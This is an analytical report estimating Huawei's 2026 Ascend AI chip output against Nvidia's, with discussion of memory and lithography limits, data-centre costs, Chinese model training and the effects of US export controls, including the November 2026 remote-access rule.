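Epoch AI estimates Huawei's AI chip output from the supply of memory, the scarcest component. For each type of Ascend chip, it works out where the memory comes from and how many chips that supply could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 |
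| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips worth about 23 million. It therefore sells 3.9 times as many chips, and each has on average 6.6 times the computing power:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. The gap is so large because Huawei is behind in both the number of chips and the computing power of each chip, and total computing power is one multiplied by the other.

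Huawei will find it hard to repeat even this result. By the table's figures, chips with foreign HBM provide about 44 percent of its computing power in 2026. Most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Chinese companies built before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The estimate of how much memory was smuggled is little more than a guess, based on jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory.

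An earlier estimate was close to Epoch AI's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expected Huawei to make 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million on very generous assumptions. Huawei's computing power would be under 3 percent of Nvidia's in the first case and 4 percent in the second. McGuire wanted to keep the export controls, and a low estimate supports that position, but Huawei would be far behind even on the generous assumptions.

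Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add little to Huawei's output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic output at about 80 percent, which would bring the national total to 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Broadcom shipped nearly twice that many for Google in the third quarter alone.

### The memory limit

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, produces plenty of ordinary DRAM but very little HBM. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of this HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

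With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 0.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 it would make about a million H100-equivalents a year, still only about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. The next table breaks down the gap in this scenario.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
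| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei's memory problem should thus ease considerably, but its weaker processors will then hold it back more. The 2028 figures are less certain, partly because Nvidia is reportedly still deciding how much memory to put in its Rubin Ultra chip. Huawei's 2028 share would be higher, at 3.2 percent, if measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory.

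Huawei's 950PR gets around the HBM shortage by using memory that appears to be closer to the kind used in phones, with less than half the bandwidth of the 950DT's HBM. Huawei intends the chip for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. It reserves HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing the answer.

This design explains why one well-informed forecast was too low. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but half of Huawei's chips now use it. Without those chips, the total would be 750,000.

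Patel and colleagues also give the best evidence that China can make enough logic dies. They estimated that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Fewer than 20,000 of those wafers would yield millions of Ascend dies a month. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100s. That would be more than four times its actual output but a sixth of Nvidia's.

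Huawei is also adding its own logic capacity. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei was building three chip plants, with more combined capacity than SMIC then had on similar lines. But more logic dies won't help much until there is memory to go with them.

CXMT doesn't seem short of money to expand. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that its shares rose almost 500 percent on their first day of trading in the summer of 2026, and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. Converting ordinary production lines to HBM is harder. CXMT needs equipment for drilling tiny vertical connections through the memory dies, and then has to get enough of the finished stacks to work. The worldwide shortage of ordinary memory probably also makes conversion less attractive, since CXMT can sell what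 it already makes at very high prices.

Huawei is designing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has data pins packed twice as densely as in the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. That could raise bandwidth, but Huawei still needs a factory that can make the memory in volume.

### The transistor limit

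SMIC's best process in mass production is 7 nm-class and fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit 137 million, but TSMC will also have advanced by then, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead in density through 2030.

Lithography limits China's ability to make AI chips, because China can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines and SMIC has to rely on older deep ultraviolet ones. China can still import some of those, including an ASML model that Patel and colleagues consider perfectly capable of making 7 nm-class chips. Huawei has also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign companies' equipment. But Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

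The older machines also cause more defects, which seems to have influenced the design of Huawei's newest chips. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. The 950 has two of about 400 square millimeters each, and less computing power on paper. Suppose that 70 percent of SMIC's phone chips, at 137 square millimeters, work. The yield formula in the previous section then gives a yield of 35 percent for 400-square-millimeter dies and 18 percent for 665-square-millimeter ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer by making the 950.

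McGuire read the drop in performance as a sign that SMIC was struggling, and suspected that TSMC had made most of the 910C's dies. Consistent with that suspicion, Patel and colleagues counted 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in violation of export controls.

As a result, individual Chinese chips are much slower than Nvidia's. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic, while the Ascend 950 can perform 2. Epoch AI expected the gap to grow from almost sevenfold to 17.5-fold in 2027, as Nvidia's Rubin chips reach 35 petaflops.

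That forecast now looks too pessimistic about Huawei, which announced in September 2026 that it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reports that the chip will double its predecessor's performance. Rubin would then be about nine times as powerful as the 960DT. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter, and *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its 4-bit performance is double what Huawei had led people to expect. Such low-precision arithmetic is mostly useful for running models, so the 960PR would do less for training. An earlier launch also doesn't increase the supply of memory for the chips.

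### Larger systems, larger packages and stacked chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks and performs about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 180 for a single Nvidia rack with 72 B300s. Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, has described the approach as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in an interview with Sun (2025) that foreign companies might make better chips but could not build a system like Huawei's.

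Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive here. In a CloudMatrix 384, as in Nvidia's rack, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips. Its planned 8,192-chip system has 64 chips in each rack and 16 racks in each pod, with another layer of switches joining the eight pods. Chips in the same rack have fast connections, but data sent to a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested.

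How much this matters depends on what the chips are used for. Many recent models are made up of many "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. A large system can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip needs less memory. The messages between chips are mostly tiny, which suits Huawei's design. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well its largest systems handle heavier traffic.

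So far the systems have also been smaller than planned. The one Huawei displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, the size of a single pod. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960 system will link 4,096 chips instead of the 15,488 originally planned, and cites experts who blame the shortage of production capacity and HBM. Networking 15,488 chips may also have been too difficult. Huawei has at least improved the optical links. In the 960 system, 5,500 of its new components replace 48,000 conventional ones and save 550 kilowatts.

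Huawei has shipped over 1,000 linked systems to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 董 describes them as Ascend 950 systems, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says they use the 910C. China's limited supply is also spread across many buyers. If each system has 384 chips, the average customer has about 1,000, far too few to train a leading model.

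Another approach is to put more silicon in each package. Huawei wants the Ascend 970 of 2028 to be four times as powerful as the 950. SMIC's process will improve density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Both make failures more likely, and a failed package wastes more good parts. TSMC is also enlarging Nvidia's packages.

Huawei's long-term hope is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. Two layers hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the chip. Huawei reports that a partly folded phone chip in 2026 had 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor and could use 41 percent less power, though not at its top speed.

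An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. Both dies in a stack have to work, so if 70 percent of phone-sized dies are good, about half of the stacks will be. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work, and only 1 to 2 percent of stacks would. Huawei could avoid some of this waste by testing dies before joining them, but it would still have to cool a chip that uses hundreds of watts, compared with about ten for a phone chip. It plans its first folded Ascend chip for 2030. Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips with much denser layers in 2028.

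### What Chinese computing costs

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of the cost. Construction began in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, used 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent.

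For comparison, Epoch AI's typical American data center costs $38 billion and supplies a gigawatt to Nvidia GB200 servers. Each 72-chip rack uses roughly 130 kilowatts, so the site would have about 550,000 chips, equivalent to 1.25 million H100s. Each H100-equivalent would cost about $30,000. By this reckoning, computing power at Horinger costs about 2.6 times as much.

The estimated cost of Horinger is about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, the same as for the American site. Epoch AI probably multiplied the site's power capacity by a standard cost. If so, the ratio shows only that Huawei's chips use 2.6 times as much power for the same computing.

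Chip prices provide a separate check. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent, though Huawei hasn't published a price. A B300 costs about $40,000 and is worth about 2.5 H100s, or $16,000 per H100-equivalent. Computing power is therefore again about 2.5 times as expensive on the Huawei chip. Memory bandwidth costs the same on both chips, so the disadvantage is smaller for a company that mainly runs models.

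Cheap electricity can't make up for the higher construction costs. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, which would cost around $1,500 a year at American prices. Even if the power were free, the savings would take decades to cover the extra $49,000 in construction costs. Plentiful power is still useful, because it lets China run inefficient chips that an American company might not have a large enough grid connection to run.

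A later building at Horinger will be even less efficient. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950 chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and drawing 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Ascend 950 has more memory bandwidth than the older 910C but less computing power.

Epoch AI has elsewhere put Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2. Colossus 2's roughly 550,000 chips are equivalent to 1.25 to 1.4 million H100s, depending on the chip model, so Horinger's share should be about 6 percent. The date of the comparison could easily explain the difference, because Horinger doubled in size between May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December, which would be 7 or 8 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if Colossus 2 didn't grow.

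### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have preferred American chips whenever they could get them. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that over 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Software was one reason. Nvidia's CUDA was twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers described as unstable and badly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

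The clearest sign of progress since then comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters at a time and learned from 35 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

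Meituan's chips have less than 80 gigabytes of memory, so they can't be Huawei's newer models and are probably the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of them would need about 33 days to train Meituan's model, LongCat. This is consistent with Meituan's account, although the company hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. The run used more than twice as much computing power as DeepSeek-R1's and about a fiftieth as much as Grok 4's. LongCat performs well below the frontier, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

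DeepSeek now uses Huawei's chips too, but probably more for running models than for training them. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training. There is no evidence that DeepSeek used them for V4's initial training. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) links to a report that DeepSeek has bought 160,000 Huawei chips. That may be a new order, or it may be a mistake, since the number is exactly ten times the leaked figure.

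Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable for running models, where Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips. For large training runs, the ratio is closer to eight or ten to one, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates and delays add up. Counting chips in H100-equivalents therefore probably overstates Huawei's strength in training.

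Even so, a developer following the frontier could train its models on these chips. Cunningham estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming it was trained on as much text as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat that training run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. To run its experiments as well, a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's chips for much of a year, or between a sixth and a third of all 950DTs made in 2026.

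Keeping up would soon take a much larger share of Huawei's output. If Chinese training runs grow 3.4-fold a year, as Moonshot's did between Kimi K2 and K2.5, the equivalent of K3's run would be almost 12 times as large by mid-2028. Finishing it in 49 days would take about 290,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of what Huawei could make that year with Chinese memory. Experiments would need more chips.

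Reports of a gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips seem to contradict these figures. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that Z.ai had finished such a site and switched on part of it. 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) repeats the report and adds that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) says the new site has at least 10,000 chips so far.

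A gigawatt site filled with Huawei's chips at Horinger's efficiency would hold the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Ten thousand chips would fill only 1 or 2 percent of the site, and filling all of it would cost far more than Z.ai has raised. Z.ai has probably finished the buildings and power supply for a gigawatt, but will have to wait years for the chips.

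### When might the gap close?

Huawei's executives have given different impressions of its progress. In August 2025 Tao Jingwen, a board member, said that companies like Huawei should already be able to largely overcome the American restrictions. In September 2026 Xu admitted that Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, according to 三立新聞網.

Huawei's published roadmap implies a longer wait. The company plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the first folded Ascend in 2030. The 970 should come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which appeared in late 2024. Huawei hopes to reach the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031 by stacking layers, while TSMC aims to reach that density in a single layer by 2029.

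McGuire doesn't expect the gap to close on present trends, and calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Blablová and Rahman expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Cunningham thinks China is close to practical self-sufficiency, but that this takes a lot of chips, power and engineering. These views are compatible, because a country can make enough chips for AI companies that follow the leaders without making enough to match them.

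Epoch AI also considered a very favorable case for Huawei. If China's memory makers expanded to 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30 percent of them for HBM, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be up to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. If Nvidia's output kept growing after 2028 at the rate Epoch AI expects until then, Huawei's share in 2030 would be 3 or 4 percent, about the same as now.

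## What have US export controls done to the cost of catching up?

US export controls have made catching up more expensive for Chinese developers, who can't simply buy the best AI chips. The increase has been smaller than the US government intended, because developers could rent American chips in other countries and smugglers brought some chips into China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop most of the renting.

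### Four years of controls

In October 2022, according to McGuire, the United States banned the export to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was then two years old. Nvidia responded with chips that stayed just inside the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, tightened the limits on both chips and chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, it also restricted high-bandwidth memory and, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), added 140 names to its Entity List, a list of organizations that need a license to receive American technology.

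The Biden administration went much further in its last week with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and it also covered the parameters of some closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

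By then Nvidia was selling China the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's computing power. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales to China of the H200, a chip with nine times the computing power that the export limits otherwise allowed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Its conditions limited shipments to China to half the number sold in the United States and required Chinese buyers to keep unauthorized users from renting the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could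 collect a 25 percent tariff.

Few of the Nvidia chips that Washington approved for sale to China reached Chinese data centers. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers and that several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. But Beijing, which wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, withheld approval for large imports. By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Together they had about two thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

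So part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was its own government's choice. That also counts against McGuire's explanation of the H20 episode, unless Beijing is now holding out for a better chip than the H200.

### Renting and smuggling

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that it could not import. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 decision by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that its export rules did not apply to providing computing power over a network. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

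Much of the renting took place in Southeast Asia. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott mentioned Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at a hearing on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). One large supplier, the Singapore company Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). At around $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 90,000 chips.

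Other chips went to China itself, in breach of the controls. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. The United States has not approved those chips for China, but a developer could have rented them legally abroad, so the signs don't prove smuggling.

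SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to up to 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt per chip, but a complete server needs more power than that. At the 1.8 kilowatts per chip of Nvidia's GB200 racks, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 830,000 chips, with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s, more than twice that of Huawei's output for 2026.

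The public evidence for this estimate comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The gap shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but it doesn't show which chips they contain, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

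Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The trade figures for Malaysia and Indonesia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, after a steep rise in 2026, and only AI servers cost that much. More expensive memory can't explain the rise, because even four terabytes of ordinary memory would cost only about $60,000 at the third quarter's average price.

The prices are good evidence that AI servers are getting through, but they don't show how many. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If all of it went on eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that would be 220,000 chips, which would use about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must be based on chips from earlier years, chips that arrived by other routes, or private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and outsiders can't check.

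Nvidia long denied that its chips were being diverted. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. By the Senate hearing of December 2026, he had changed his mind and said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) describes his defense as being that Nvidia did not know about the smuggling.

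Huang also told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

### How the November 2026 rule works

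BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls from owning chips to using them remotely. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore office. Suppliers and data centers have to investigate who owns their customers. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not formally a ban.

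"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

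12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. About 220 B300s, or roughly three racks, reach the threshold.

This is very little for a company that trains leading models. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take almost seven months to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training, and more than three years to repeat Kimi K3's if Cunningham's estimate of K3's compute is right. Splitting the work among several data centers doesn't help, because BIS adds together the computing power of sites that are networked to work as one.

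The rule also covers changes of use. A data center that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a license before it starts renting a significant amount to Chinese ones, even if it got the chips from a previous owner. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users.

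Late entrants outside China also face new restrictions. A new rule requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Singaporean start-up buying its own chips must therefore wait for a license that an American cloud company in Singapore doesn't need. Most other countries, including those in the European Union, benefit from the rule because it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

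The controls still have gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Enforcement also depends partly on other governments, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

### Effects so far

In early December 2026 the rule was barely two weeks old, so most of the evidence on its effects is what companies expect to happen. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. If compute is what limits Moonshot's pace, a doubling of the interval implies that about half of its compute is overseas.

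Longer intervals between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. If every Moonshot model were that far behind at release, the company's best model would average 7.4 months behind with a release every six months, and 10.4 months behind with one every 12. Other Chinese developers might release something better in between, in which case the national lag would grow by less. A developer with less compute might also produce weaker models, which would lengthen the lag further.

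Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, was already late, reportedly in part because of the safeguards against distillation. The new rule took effect too late to have caused much of that delay, but one of Reuters' sources said the rule could push the release from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Suppliers reacted more quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Asian data centers have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

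The loss of Chinese customers may have slightly lowered prices for everyone else. The Business Times reports that the cost of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If that loss caused the drop, the controls have made entry a little cheaper for non-Chinese companies. But AI stocks fell sharply in the same month, and some buyers may just have become more cautious.

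*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the new restrictions and the limits on distillation could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027.

There is more data on the earlier controls, but it is hard to interpret. Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and then shrank, even though the US tightened the controls at the end of that year. The lag might have shrunk further without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed.

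### What the controls add to the bill

The cost to a developer depends on what it uses instead of the chips it can't buy. Going by specifications and estimated prices, computing power costs about 2.5 times as much on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's. The difference is larger for big training runs, where an Nvidia GB300 costs about twice as much as a Huawei Ascend but does the work of eight to ten of them, so computing power costs four to five times as much on Huawei's chips.

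A developer can absorb this by spending more or by falling further behind. Under the formulas used earlier, a follower's bill falls by a factor of 15.6 for each year of lag. If its computing costs *m* times as much and its budget stays the same, its lag grows by

log(m) ÷ log(15.6)

years. The table applies this to three cases, the first of which assumes that Nvidia passes the whole tariff on to the buyer.

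| What the developer uses | Cost of computing, compared with unrestricted Nvidia chips | Added lag on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed Nvidia chips with a 25 percent tariff | 1.25 times | 1 month |
| Huawei chips, by specification | 2.5 times | 4 months |
| Huawei chips, in large training runs | 4 to 5 times | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are based on algorithmic efficiency improving threefold a year. If it improves tenfold a year, which may be more accurate for a developer that learns from the leaders, Huawei's chips add about three months if they perform to specification, and four to five months if they perform as they do in large training runs. The estimates also exclude the cost of moving software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and the cost of failed runs, such as DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

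A well-funded company could afford the extra cost. At the rental rates used earlier, Kimi K3's final run would cost about $30 million to $135 million on Nvidia's chips, and four to five times that would be roughly $115 million to $675 million. Experiments would cost several times as much again. Finding the chips is a bigger problem. Huawei can't make enough for its Chinese customers, so even a developer with the money may have to wait.

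Few Chinese developers have had to bear the full cost so far, because they could combine Huawei's chips with older, rented or smuggled American ones. Renting a chip in Malaysia presumably cost them about as much as it cost anyone else. The November rule, if BIS enforces it, could therefore raise their costs more than the earlier controls did.

### Should Nvidia sell to China?

McGuire argues against selling the H200 to China because of the amount of computing power involved. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, the country would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could each have 750,000 chips, enough for a data center almost three times as large as the biggest one in late 2025. The sales would use only about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year.

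Epoch AI's later estimates support the comparison with China's own production. Three million H200s would provide more than three times as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output would still fall far short of that in 2028. But McGuire's scenario also depended on Beijing letting the chips in, and it mostly did not.

McGuire also warned that Chinese cloud companies could use American chips, or Chinese ones they no longer needed, to build subsidized data centers in other countries. That would hurt American cloud companies, but it would give late entrants in developing countries another supplier and probably lower prices.

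Nvidia argues that staying out of China would hurt the United States. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The wider argument is that Chinese developers without access to Nvidia's chips will write software for Huawei's instead, and their purchases will pay for Huawei to improve. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake because China provided 20 to 25 percent of its revenue before the controls.

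This argument is weak in the short run. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so selling H200s to China would mostly add to the country's computing power rather than take sales from Huawei. The argument is stronger over several years, because companies invest more readily in factories when they can count on customers. Shortages encourage deals like ByteDance's $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT.

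Both Washington and Beijing are protecting Huawei's market. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then kept out most of the H200s, although Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell both. Lifting the controls would therefore not necessarily give Nvidia its Chinese customers back.

The Chinese analysts Tao quotes in Global Times expect the effects to differ between training and everyday use. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, thought a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Xiang Ligang, an industry expert, said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. But he thought China could match or possibly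 beat the United States at making useful AI affordable for widespread use. Xiang's remark about the gap is notable because the state-owned Global Times, which printed it, has good reason to play down the controls.

Others argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's memory-saving designs are an example, but Lambert judged that Chinese developers are only slightly more efficient overall. To offset the cost of training on Huawei's chips, they would need a lasting efficiency advantage of four to five times.

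### Separating the controls from other causes

If the Chinese lag grows to ten months during 2027, the export controls might be the cause, but so might the safeguards against distillation, Beijing's limits on imports, the memory shortage, a fall in investment, or faster progress at the leading American companies.

Rental prices would be the most direct measure of how much the controls add to developers' costs. If an hour on a B300 costs three times as much in China as in countries without restrictions, the controls are adding a great deal, but if the prices are similar, they are adding little. China's own import limits would also raise prices there, but only for chips that Washington permits and Beijing doesn't. Washington has not approved Blackwell chips such as the B300, so American controls would be the more likely cause of a higher price for them.

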